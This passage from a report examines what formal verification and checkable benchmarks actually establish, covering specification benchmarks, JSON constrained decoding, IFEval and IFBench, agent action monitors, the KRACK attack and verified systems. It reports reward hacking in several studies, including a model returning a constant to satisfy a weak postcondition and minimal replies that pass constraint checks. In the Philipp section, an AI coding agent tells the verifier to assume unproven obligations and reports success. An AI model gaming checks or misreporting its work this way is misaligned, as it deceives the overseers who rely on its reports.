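A fault counts in the denominator only if it comes before the assertion and the program reaches the assertion. Otherwise, an assertion that a list is sorted would score lower because of a mistake ten lines later.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for writing code, scored 0.89 for valid syntax, 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for completeness. An assertion is correct if it holds when the correct program runs. A model that wrote only trivial assertions, such as that a list's length is at least 0, would have scored close to 1 for correctness, so the score of 0.63 suggests that Qwen often attempted a substantial claim and got it wrong. After Le-Anh and colleagues trained it on assertions that had caught deliberately inserted bugs, its completeness rose to 0.68 and its correctness to 0.81.

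A completeness score depends on which faults researchers choose. In *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), Claude-4.5 scored 0.21 for completeness against the full set of faults, but 0.29 without those written by language models. The method can also penalise a good specification when a task has several right answers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out that changing one valid output may produce another, which the specification should accept.

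Testing only the postcondition leaves preconditions unchecked. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a handwritten specification that accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition excluded all the inputs the program had to handle. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting any case outside the precondition as accepted, so a specification with an impossible precondition rejects nothing and scores zero. Models make milder versions of this mistake. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a model-written specification for a program that swaps upper and lower case. The specification passed verification, although it excluded valid characters such as "+" and allowed a lowercase letter to become any capital letter.

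Seeded faults also cannot show whether the original program was right. If the program meant to return the largest number actually returns the last one, the specification "the result equals the last number" rejects every fault that changes the result and gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore need a program they trust, or answers from another source, before they can take a high score to mean that a specification fits the task.

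### Results for stronger models

With stronger models, the main problem is not always that specifications are too weak to reject wrong outputs. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing specifications for HumanEval's 164 problems in Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each specification first had to accept all the right outputs, on average about 756 per problem, and then reject ten wrong outputs produced by deliberately introduced faults. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 46 specifications that passed the first stage, GPT-5 had 25 and Claude 4.5 Opus had 24, and all of these also passed the second.

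The second stage was somewhat lenient, because the researchers attempted a proof only when a model first judged that the specification would accept the wrong output. HumanEval's problems are also simple, which leaves less room for a specification to be loose. Still, Yang and colleagues found that the first obstacle was writing valid Rocq, which even Gemini 3 Pro Preview managed for only 78% of the problems. The low totals partly reflect the difficulty of the proofs. Only 50 of the 164 specifications written by human experts passed the first stage when Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs.

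Models write better specifications when the procedure checks what a specification leaves out. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model split a description into single requirements and write tests for each one, including wrong outputs that the specification must reject. When a test fails, the model revises the clause for that requirement. With Claude Opus 4.5, this procedure scored 86.6% on the specification task of VERINA, a benchmark in the proof language Lean. Claude-4.5 scored 0.21 in *POSTCONDBENCH*, but the tasks and scoring methods differ, so the procedure can't account for the whole gap.

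### Training on verifier acceptance

Training can give a model a preference for easy properties even if it did not start with one. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned rewards for writing programs that met specifications supplied with the tasks. One postcondition required only that the result not be negative, so the model could earn the full reward by writing a program that returned a constant.

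In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications, rewarded them for passing the Dafny verifier, and tracked how strong the specifications were. They measured strength against reference specifications written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A new specification counted as strong if it allowed at least the same inputs as the reference and guaranteed at least as much about the output. The verifier could check both conditions. A second version of the training also rewarded strength. The table gives results for models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters.

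| Training | 3B: verified | 3B: strong | 14B: verified | 14B: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 26.6% | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Reward for acceptance only | 85.2% | 30.7% | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Reward for acceptance and strength | 75.0% | 44.7% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

When rewarded only for acceptance, the 14B model verified far more specifications, but the share of all its specifications that were strong barely rose. If all the strong specifications were also verified, strong ones fell from 54% of the verified specifications to 40%. Under the same assumption, they fell from 54% to 22% for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. Yan and colleagues also report that the overall share of strong specifications kept falling during this training. It presumably rose first, since it ended slightly above where it started.

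In one task, a program searches a square grid for a princess, marked "p", and returns her position. The reference postcondition requires the position to be inside the grid and to contain a "p". The model trained only on acceptance required each coordinate to be at least −1 and less than the grid's width. This is true and easy to prove, but it does little more than constrain the output's format. The model trained on both acceptance and strength required a "p" at the returned position, or no "p" anywhere in the grid if the program returned −1 for both coordinates.

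This experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of checkability than the surveys could, because the task stayed the same and only the reward changed. It used small models and short programs, and another model wrote the reference specifications. Even so, a team that compared the two 14B models by verification rate alone would choose the one with the weaker specifications.

Huang and colleagues found a milder pattern in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, its specifications rejected 17.8% of seeded wrong outputs. Training on acceptance raised this to 19.1%, and adding a reward for rejecting wrong outputs raised it to 22.2%. Neither version rewarded plainly empty specifications such as "true", which may explain why training on acceptance did no harm here. When the researchers rewarded only the rejection of wrong outputs, the specifications rejected 29.4%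 of them, but fewer specifications verified than before training.

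## Language models checked for format and for permitted actions

Developers of working products rarely prove anything about what a language model writes. More often, they check each output as it appears. One common check is whether the output has the required format. When the model can act through tools, such as a payment system, another check compares each action with a list of rules. Both checks are easy to run and reliable within their scope, so people can easily forget how narrow it is.

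### How masking guarantees the format

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding filters the tokens before the software picks.

Suppose a company uses a model to read invoices and wants each result as JSON, such as {"total": 120}. A grammar defines which strings are valid. Once the model has written the field name and the colon, the filter works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one again. A digit can come next, but the word "about" can't. The filter does this at every step and lets the model stop only when the string is complete. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the step as

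P_C(token) = P(token) / Z if the grammar allows the token, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Every invalid string therefore has probability zero, however badly the model reads invoices. The main exception is an output that reaches a length limit before its closing bracket.

The mask doesn't change the relative probability of two valid answers. Suppose the right total is 120, the amount before tax is 100, and the model gives "120" a probability of 60%, "100" 20% and "about" 20%. Masking removes "about", which raises "120" to 75% and "100" to 25%. The accounting software would have rejected the fifth of outputs that the mask prevents, and somebody might have looked at the invoice. Now it rejects none, and records the wrong total a quarter of the time instead of a fifth.

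Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens to rejected outputs. It is probably a good one for the dosing assistant, where a malformed message is itself a hazard. But if rejected outputs go to a person, the mask removes a useful warning.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether masking makes models less accurate. In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to use formats such as JSON, and several later papers attributed the decline to masking. *The Format Tax* (2026) compared masked and unmasked outputs under the same prompt and found only a small gap, which suggests that most of the decline comes from asking for the format.

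Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't make the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the format allows that answer. A format that accepts only whole numbers, for example, would rule out the correct total for an invoice of 119.50. In one of their tests, six small models reasoned in ordinary text to find the last letters of several names, and a larger model extracted each final answer. Masking the larger model's output raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Their scoring treats a right answer in an unreadable format as wrong, which favours masking.

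Letting a model reason before the mask applies may matter most for small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters may need to write out their reasoning, and that a rigid format can force that reasoning into fields designed for other software.

### Valid JSON with wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often well-formed outputs are right. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema describing the fields the JSON must contain. The sources were Wikipedia passages, meeting transcripts and text from scanned documents. The table shows overall results for three of the models.

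| Model | Outputs that fit the schema | Values correct | Outputs with every value correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| Schematron-8B | 98.7% | 73.1% | 37.0% |

A buyer who looked only at the first column would prefer Schematron-8B to GLM-4.7, although Schematron-8B gets fewer values right. Accuracy also varied far more between sources than you would expect from the format results. The best model got 83.0% of values right on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings.

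The scoring is strict. A value gets no credit if it is "United States" where the reference has "American", or if it is a correct list item in the wrong position. On a more lenient measure that gives credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%. The researchers, who work for a software vendor, turned off or minimized the models' reasoning and used only 115 meeting records. A company using a newer model with reasoning switched on would probably see fewer errors, but it would still have to measure them, because outputs can pass the schema check 99.3% of the time and have almost any rate of wrong values.

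A schema can also restrict an answer's content as well as its format. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish format constraints from validity constraints, which exclude answers that could not be right, such as those with the wrong type or length. Validity constraints gave the most consistent gains in their experiments, up to 17.4%. The company with the invoices could cap the total at the largest order it ever places. This would catch some misplaced decimal points, but not a pre-tax amount given as the total. The cap is as easy to check as the brackets and commas, and is more relevant to paying the right amount.

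### Instructions that a program can mark

Developers also want to know whether a model follows instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced a test for this, called IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. One reason they gave was that misunderstood instructions could have dire results in healthcare or autonomous systems. But human graders are slow and expensive, AI graders make mistakes, and people disagree about whether a text has "a funny tone". The researchers therefore chose 25 types of instruction that they considered "either easy to verify or common in real-world applications", such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas.

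One of the 541 prompts in IFEval asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words, so a short answer that named the wrong person would pass. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 77% of the prompts. Two years later, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this skill carries over to new instructions. Its test, IFBench, has 58 new types of constraint. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval. However, they had also looked for difficult constraints, such as writing two statements for every question, so part of the drop must reflect harder tasks.

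Their training experiment is better evidence. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for meeting IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, so some of the skill transferred to other constraints that a program can check. But its score on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge assesses answers as a whole, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One overtrained model, given a maths problem about a flower shop and a list of words to include, filled its answer with those words, repeated many times. Adding a reward for general quality brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score was then only 30.

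Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in much stronger models. Three AI judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the researchers also required it to include exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The judges gave this reply 2 out of 10, but IFBench counts it as a success. Yoon and colleagues say that Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, assesses instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores.

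They also trained small models in five configurations. Rewarding only the program's checks raised the average share of constraints met from 27% to 45% but lowered the average quality rating from 4.5 to 3.0. On three other tests, which use written criteria and cover more than format, the trained models beat the originals in 14 of 45 comparisons.

A second version of the training avoided most of the loss in quality, though some loss may be unavoidable because a constraint can make a request harder to answer well. This version added a small bonus when the original model assigned the answer a high probability as a reply to the request without the constraint. The share of constraints met rose only to 35%, but quality stayed at about 4.6, and the trained models beat the originals in 40 of the 45 comparisons.

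IFBench shares IFEval's main limit. Pyatkin and colleagues asked users what constraints they had tried, then kept only those that were easy to check with a program. They acknowledge that many real constraints are not. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many. It describes an attempt to build automatic checks for real requests to a company's AI systems, in which only about 33% of the sampled requests made it through. Some of the others presumably dropped out for reasons other than being hard to check, such as a faulty checking program.

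Other tests also check content. *LIFT* (2026) describes InFoBench, which breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements, some of them about what the answer has to contain. Such tests take much more human work to write.

### Translating rules for agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by issuing refunds. A company might want its agent to check a customer's identity before every refund. To enforce this automatically, somebody has to translate the rule into a formal language so that a program called a monitor can check each proposed action against it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing such rules and identified this translation as the bottleneck.

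*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models translate English descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL, a language that planning software can read. The software could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations and find a plan for 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right task. The best result, 34.2%, came from a smaller model that the researchers had trained for the purpose. When a translation is wrong, the software can still produce a valid plan, but for a different task from the one described in English.

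These figures may not apply directly to safety rules. The tasks, which involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting tiles, specify goals, not prohibitions. Many translations failed because the model declared object types that the supplied definitions didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

Newer models also do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models about 60 problems from the same benchmark and up to two chances to repair each translation. GPT-5.5 got the meaning right in 93% of cases and Opus 4.7 in all of them.

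Translations are harder to judge when the task involves quantities and durations, as a rule about the time between two doses would. On 60 such tasks, 98% of GPT-5.5's translations and 93% of Opus 4.7's passed every automatic check, including a review by an AI critic, but only 7% and 25%, respectively, matched the reference translation. A translation can describe the right task without matching the reference, so the true accuracy could be much higher. The AI critic's reviews can't establish the true accuracy, because the critic agreed with the researchers on only 13 of the 24 outputs they checked by hand.

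### Blocking actions and finishing tasks

Even a well-translated rule applies to single actions, while users care about whole tasks. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even though up to 94% of unsafe actions were blocked.

One percentage is of unsafe actions and the other is of tasks. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task, and the monitor has an independent 94% chance of stopping each one, it stops all ten only 54% of the time. Stopping an unsafe action also doesn't complete the task. The other 95% of tasks didn't necessarily end in harm, because the agent may have got stuck without harming anyone.

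Other systems in the review did better. Agent-C uses a form of constrained decoding to guide the model towards a permitted action, whereas a simpler monitor would only refuse the forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and a measure of task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and took only milliseconds to check each rule.

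Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims on GRADE, a scale from medical research. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. This rating means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The seven include the translation figures and the disappointing result about blocking, as well as the 100% compliance figure.

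The other two claims reached "moderate". One is that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark. The other is that models write syntactically correct formulas more than 90% of the time when they translate rules into temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. So the evidence about syntax is stronger than the evidence about meaning, probably in part because any parser can check syntax, while checking meaning requires a trusted reference.

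Only one person screened the original papers for the review, and a later search found ten earlier papers that appeared to qualify but were missing from the 38.

A monitor can also permit an action whose content is harmful. An agent that repairs software, for example, must be allowed to edit files. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined 1,030 runs of code-writing agents on security tasks. In 170 of them, the new code was syntactically valid and passed the available functional checks but contained a security flaw. One agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe command it was supposed to remove. The tests used only harmless inputs, so they passed. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, and every task involved security, so the rate of about one in six doesn't carry over to current models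 or to ordinary programming.

### Wording for a safety case

Each of these checks supports a narrow claim, and it is easy to write a broader one by mistake.

| Check | A safety case may write | It may not write, on this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | "Every completed output fits the schema." | "The values in the output are correct." |
| IFEval or IFBench score | "The model met this share of the listed constraints on these prompts." | "The model follows instructions." |
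| Parser and planner accept a translated task | "The translation is well formed, and a plan exists for it." | "The translation means what the original text meant." |
| Monitor that blocks listed actions | "The monitor stops every listed action that reaches it." | "The agent completes its tasks safely." |

The permitted claims about constrained decoding and monitors depend on the rest of the system. The schema has to match the one the receiving software uses, and the team has to show that the agent can't act by a route the monitor doesn't cover. If it can show this, the narrow claims are useful. Constrained decoding ensures that the software can read every completed output, and a monitor on the only route to the database can block the deletion of patient records whatever the model writes.

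## Cases in which the proof held and the system failed

In several documented cases, people proved a narrow property of a system and nobody found a mistake in the proof, but the system still did what it was supposed to prevent. Sometimes they had chosen the property because they could prove it, and in other cases they had apparently not anticipated what went wrong.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2, the protocol that has protected most Wi-Fi networks for years, is meant to stop anyone within radio range from reading or altering traffic. A device and an access point (usually a router) use a four-message handshake to confirm that they share a password and to agree on a fresh key. An encryption scheme then uses the key to protect the data.

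In 2005 He, Sundararajan and three colleagues proved that the key in WPA2's handshake stays secret, and that each side confirms the other's identity, even if an attacker tampers with or replays messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as a device never reuses a nonce, a number meant to be used once, with the same key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) lists both results among the reasons WPA2 had appeared secure. Another reason it lists is that for a decade the only attacks had involved guessing passwords.

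A repeated nonce is dangerous because of how the encryption works. The device turns the key and the nonce into a string of bits, K, and combines it with the message, P:

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K.

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. If two messages use the same keystream K, an attacker who can guess the first message, P₁, can calculate K = C₁ ⊕ P₁ from its ciphertext, C₁. She can then read the second message as P₂ = C₂ ⊕ K without knowing the key that generated K.

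WPA2 avoids repeating a nonce by using a counter that starts at zero when the device installs the key and goes up with every packet. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that resets this counter. The device installs the key after the third handshake message and confirms this with the fourth. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point receives no confirmation and sends the third again. The device then reinstalls the same key, resets the nonce to zero, and encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used. The attack was worse on some Linux and Android devices, which installed a key consisting entirely of zeros.

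The 2017 key reinstallation attack on WPA2 did not contradict the security proof for the handshake or the one for the encryption. The attacker doesn't learn the agreed key and can't forge handshake messages, so everything proved about the handshake in 2005 remains true. The encryption proof holds only if nonces never repeat, and nobody had shown that the handshake ensures this. The 2005 model did not specify when a device installs its key, so it could not rule out installing the key twice, which resets the nonces and makes them repeat.

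Matthew Green, a cryptographer, argues in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that nobody had looked closely at the two parts together because doing so is "just plain hard", as the number of cases to analyse grows exponentially when protocols get more complicated. One reader commented that combining the proofs would have been easy, and that somebody would have done it if the standards body had required it. Green also blames the standard, which contained no formal description of the handshake's states and was difficult for outside researchers to obtain.

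Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) give better evidence that difficulty played a part in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*. They point out that researchers had analysed other complex protocols in detail, including TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, but had neglected WPA2 despite its enormous use. They conjecture that WPA2 put researchers off because several of its mechanisms share nonces and counters and interact in unpredictable ways, whereas TLS 1.3 is relatively easy to analyse. If so, researchers were choosing whole systems, as well as properties, by how easily they could check them.

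Many protocol verifiers would also have missed KRACK, because they assume perfect cryptography, meaning that an attacker without the key can't read encrypted messages. Under that assumption a repeated nonce does no harm, however carefully somebody models the handshake. Cremers and colleagues relaxed the assumption in Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols. Their model was open to the attack until they added certain fixes. They then proved that, with those fixes, the keys stay secret and the handshake still authenticates both sides.

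A proof was worth having by then, because informal arguments for the fixes had already failed. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed the earlier defences by combining handshake messages with messages for a power-saving sleep mode. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected and that formal modelling would help.

The original flaw may also simply have been overlooked. Vanhoef found it while rereading OpenBSD code, when he noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. Anyone with the code could have asked that question without a verifier.

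### Advice to an aircraft, one moment at a time

The properties for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark, are about the hazard, a mid-air collision, but each covers only a single set of measurements and the advice that follows from it. Researchers call this open-loop verification. In closed-loop verification, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, the network controls something that moves, and the property concerns what happens over time.

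A network can give acceptable advice at every moment and still lead an aircraft into a collision. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and the property forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict". The network could advise a slight left turn, then a slight right turn, then left again, satisfying the property throughout while the aircraft weaves into the intruder. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft and found unsafe encounters.

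Bak also co-wrote the VNN-COMP 2025 report, so at least some of the people who work with the open-loop benchmark know its limits very well. Tools for closed-loop analysis also exist, and two of the 2025 entrants, CORA and NNV, can do it. Somebody certifying a drone has to include the aircraft in the analysis, although a contest between network verifiers can reasonably leave it out.

### Two bits per coefficient

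*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) is a rare record of why a team proved one thing and not another. Philipp supervised AI coding agents that wrote security software, including its specifications and proof annotations, in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. The verifier, GNATprove, divides a proof into individual statements called proof obligations, and it proved all 49,280 of them.

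One of the programs implemented FrodoKEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key that should resist attack by a quantum computer. If the program computes the wrong result, it may fail to agree on a key with other software, or agree on a weaker one. The proof covered run-time errors, such as reading outside an array or producing a number too large to store.

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes. The agents' code always packed two bits of the message into each coefficient (one of the numbers it calculates with), which is correct only for the smallest size. Packing the wrong number of bits doesn't make a program crash or read the wrong memory, so every proof obligation passed. The smallest size also passed its known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published results. Only the known-answer tests for the larger sizes revealed the mistake.

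A second error got further. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, derives its keys by joining four fields and hashing them:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id).

The agents' version swapped H and X when deriving the encryption keys. All 1,190 proof obligations for the SSH program passed, and the opening handshake succeeded because the steps it checks depend only on H. But the first encrypted packet exchanged with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, failed. Testing exposed the error only because someone else had written the program at the other end. Two copies of the faulty program would presumably have communicated without error, since both would have derived the same wrong keys.

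The agents proved that the code computes the right result for hash functions, the AES cipher and a key-exchange method called X25519, which Philipp describes as "the primitives whose mathematics are simple enough to model". For FrodoKEM, every other post-quantum scheme and every communication protocol, they proved only the absence of run-time errors. By Philipp's own account, the property proved for FrodoKEM was chosen because it could be checked. He discloses these limits properly, listing for each program what the agents proved and which tests cover the rest.

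Proving more about the code might not have caught the FrodoKEM error. An agent that believed the number was always two could have written two into the specification, and the verifier would have confirmed that the code matched. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a verifier can read, so that the agent no longer writes the specification that the code is checked against.

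The SSH error looks more like an oversight. Philipp reports that nobody had specified the order of the four fields, which would have required no advanced mathematics. He recommends adding Tamarin, the prover used for the Wi-Fi analysis, to check the protocols' security, but notes that it would not have caught the swap, which is a failure to follow the standard.

The agents sometimes narrowed what the proof covered themselves. In an early version of another scheme, ML-KEM, an agent could not prove some obligations, so it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and banned it. Agents then began excluding pieces of code from verification, which he could not ban outright because some code, such as the part that opens network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

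The easy proofs were still worth doing, because they rule out run-time errors, which can expose secret keys. Writing FrodoKEM and proving it free of such errors took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had taken roughly six weeks to produce a comparable program and proof.

### Bugs around three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. The hazard is that a server crashes, loses data or gives a client a wrong answer. The developers of IronFleet and Verdi had set out to prove that their groups of servers behave like a single reliable one. Chapar's developers had aimed for a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, under which a client that sees the effect of an event can also see its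 cause.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it on faulty networks and file systems, and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not require each request to take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | The verifier could accept an incorrect program after an interruption |
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
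| Verified protocols | 0 | |

A bug in Chapar's shim layer, the unverified code between the verified program and the operating system or network, broke the system's central guarantee. The verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the shim layer sent updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate them. Suppose client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. If the network delivers A's first update again after the second, one of the servers overwrites "Request" with "NA". Client C can then read "Reply" but find "NA" under the first key.

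In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of a key. The server carried out both, and later requests for ordinary keys returned the wrong values.

These developers had chosen a hard property to verify, since protocols for keeping servers consistent are notoriously difficult. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the records of mature, unverified systems, but none in the verified ones in more than eight months of work, although they looked for them specifically. The 16 bugs they did find were in more routine parts, namely the specifications, shim layers and supporting tools. The developers may have left out the code that interacts with the operating system because it is awkward to verify, but it wasn't hard to test. The routine parts typically came to a few hundred lines, and a toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test them detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

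Jones (2017), in a mailing-list post with the same title as the study, objected to the comparison with unverified systems. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources, and the study can't show this. It also covers only three systems, all research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

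### The word "verified"

Long before any of these systems existed, people disputed whether the proofs about VIPER, a British microprocessor intended for safety-critical uses, justified its promoters' claims. Avra Cohn, who published work in 1989 on the correctness of its design, warned against ever letting the word "verified" "confer a false sense of security". Goguen (2006), in *Theorem Proving and Algebra*, quotes the warning and builds on her main point, that verification relates a model of the chip to a model of what its designers intended. Neither model is complete, because models deliberately leave things out.

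Goguen listed what else has to go right before a verified chip works as intended. It must be manufactured and installed correctly, and it needs the right data and power supply. There must not be too much electromagnetic radiation nearby, and users must not override its warnings. He argued that the most anyone can truthfully say of a "verified chip" is that certain kinds of design errors have become far less likely. He thought this well worth having, but he also thought that knowingly misleading people about the reliability of a critical system was a grave moral offence and perhaps ought to be a crime.

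Most of the items on his list have little to do with choosing properties because they can be checked. A theorem prover cannot establish that a factory will make a chip correctly, whichever property the team chooses. The team can only state the assumption and have somebody inspect the factory.

### Proofs that covered the hazard

A compiler translates the code a programmer writes into instructions for a processor. If the translation contains an error, a correct program can behave wrongly, and proofs about the original code no longer apply to what runs. Philipp's programs have this weakness because he used an unverified compiler.

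CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original does, which is almost exactly what users need from a compiler. By the mid-2010s, researchers using large-scale testing had found thousands of bugs in conventional compilers such as GCC and LLVM, but no case in which the verified part of CompCert produced wrong code. The proof does not cover some of the code that reads the original program and writes out the result.

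The property fits so well partly because a compiler has little to do with the physical world. Its input and output are both in languages that one can define mathematically, so very little depends on assumptions about roads, patients or pilots.

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls what other programs may do with the machine. Every program on the machine depends on it, so an error in the kernel could defeat protections everywhere else. seL4's developers proved that the code does what its specification requires, but this kind of proof does not cover timing. As Philipp points out, code that always computes the right answer can still reveal a secret by how long it takes.

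The CompCert and seL4 teams took on difficult proofs, and the properties they proved were checkable because someone was willing to fund the work. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas et al., 2026) cites a survey of 32 deployed verified systems in which the largest projects needed dedicated experts and several person-years of work.

### Memory safety in Rust

Rust is a programming language whose compiler prevents most memory errors, such as reading data the program has already discarded. Its standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses, also contains code marked "unsafe", where programmers must prevent some of these errors themselves. About 7,500 of the library's functions are unsafe, and another 3,000 are safe to call but have unsafe code inside. Developers had reported more than 74 bugs in the library's safety guarantees over three years, so the risk is real, and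 tools can check that code is free of memory errors.

Cook and colleagues describe a public campaign, launched in November 2024, that offers rewards for proofs. Volunteers wrote 725 proof setups by hand for a verifier called Kani before progress levelled off. The organisers then built a tool that automatically generated setups for 16,748 of the library's functions and skipped the other 17,207. The success rates below are calculated from their counts.

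| Kind of function | Automatic proofs attempted | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10,977 | 10,194 | 93% |
| Safe, with unsafe code inside | 1,126 | 970 | 86% |
| Unsafe | 4,645 | 806 | 17% |
| Total | 16,748 | 11,970 | 71% |

The proofs succeeded least often in the code with the most obvious risk, partly because an unsafe function may be fine only if its caller meets some condition, such as supplying a valid address. An automatic proof fails if nobody has written that condition down. The proofs of safe functions are also worth more than they might seem, because Kani follows every call into any unsafe code beneath them.

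Of the 806 successes for unsafe functions, 622 had no written condition. Cook and colleagues treat these as candidates for further review, since each function may be harmless or may be unsafe for a reason that Kani can't detect. Kani does not check for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordination, or for violations of Rust's rules on when two pointers may refer to the same data. The automatic tool also skipped 9,635 functions because they work with many types of data. Neither of the campaign's two challenges on code that runs in parallel has an accepted solution.

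The campaign found no new memory-safety flaws. Cook and colleagues credit Rust's existing tests, which is plausible, since developers had been looking for such flaws for years with a tool that covers some of the errors Kani misses. Gaps in the new proofs may also explain the result, since they could have left a flaw involving parallel code undetected.

The campaign did find mistakes in the library's stated requirements. Some functions lacked the "unsafe" label they needed, some comments gave the wrong conditions for safe use, and some documentation was wrong about when a function would stop the program. A programmer who follows a wrong safety comment can cause the memory error the comment was supposed to prevent. Writing the conditions formally revealed these mistakes, which supports the argument that easy proofs help with harder work. Randomised testing also found that some specialised processor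 operations gave wrong results.

For their proof about the library's linked list, contributors used a different tool, VeriFast, which required small changes to the code. They then used a second program to check that every behaviour of the original is also a behaviour of the changed version, so the proof also applies to the original. The teams who shrank or replaced networks for VNN-COMP had no equivalent check. VeriFast doesn't fully check the rules on shared pointers either, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge.

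### Ease or oversight

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often a proof misses the hazard. People write about verified systems more often when they fail in interesting ways than when they run quietly for years, but some failures are never traced to the limits of a proof. To make an estimate, researchers would have to select verified systems without regard to what went wrong, then compare each system's proven properties with its hazards and later failures. Fonseca and colleagues come closest to this, but they studied only three prototypes.

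Like the surveys, most of these records don't show why a team chose its property. That would require notes from the time, listing the properties the team considered and its reasons for dropping some. Philipp's remark about simple mathematics comes closest to such a note. Green, like Cremers and colleagues, was explaining other people's choices more than ten years after the original proof.

The two problems need different remedies. If Verdi's developers had not considered that a request might arrive in pieces, one question from a reviewer could have been enough. With FrodoKEM, Philipp already knew that the proofs did not cover whether the code computed the right result. He needed either a harder proof or a test of every size, and the tests were much less work.

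## Published safety arguments for frontier models

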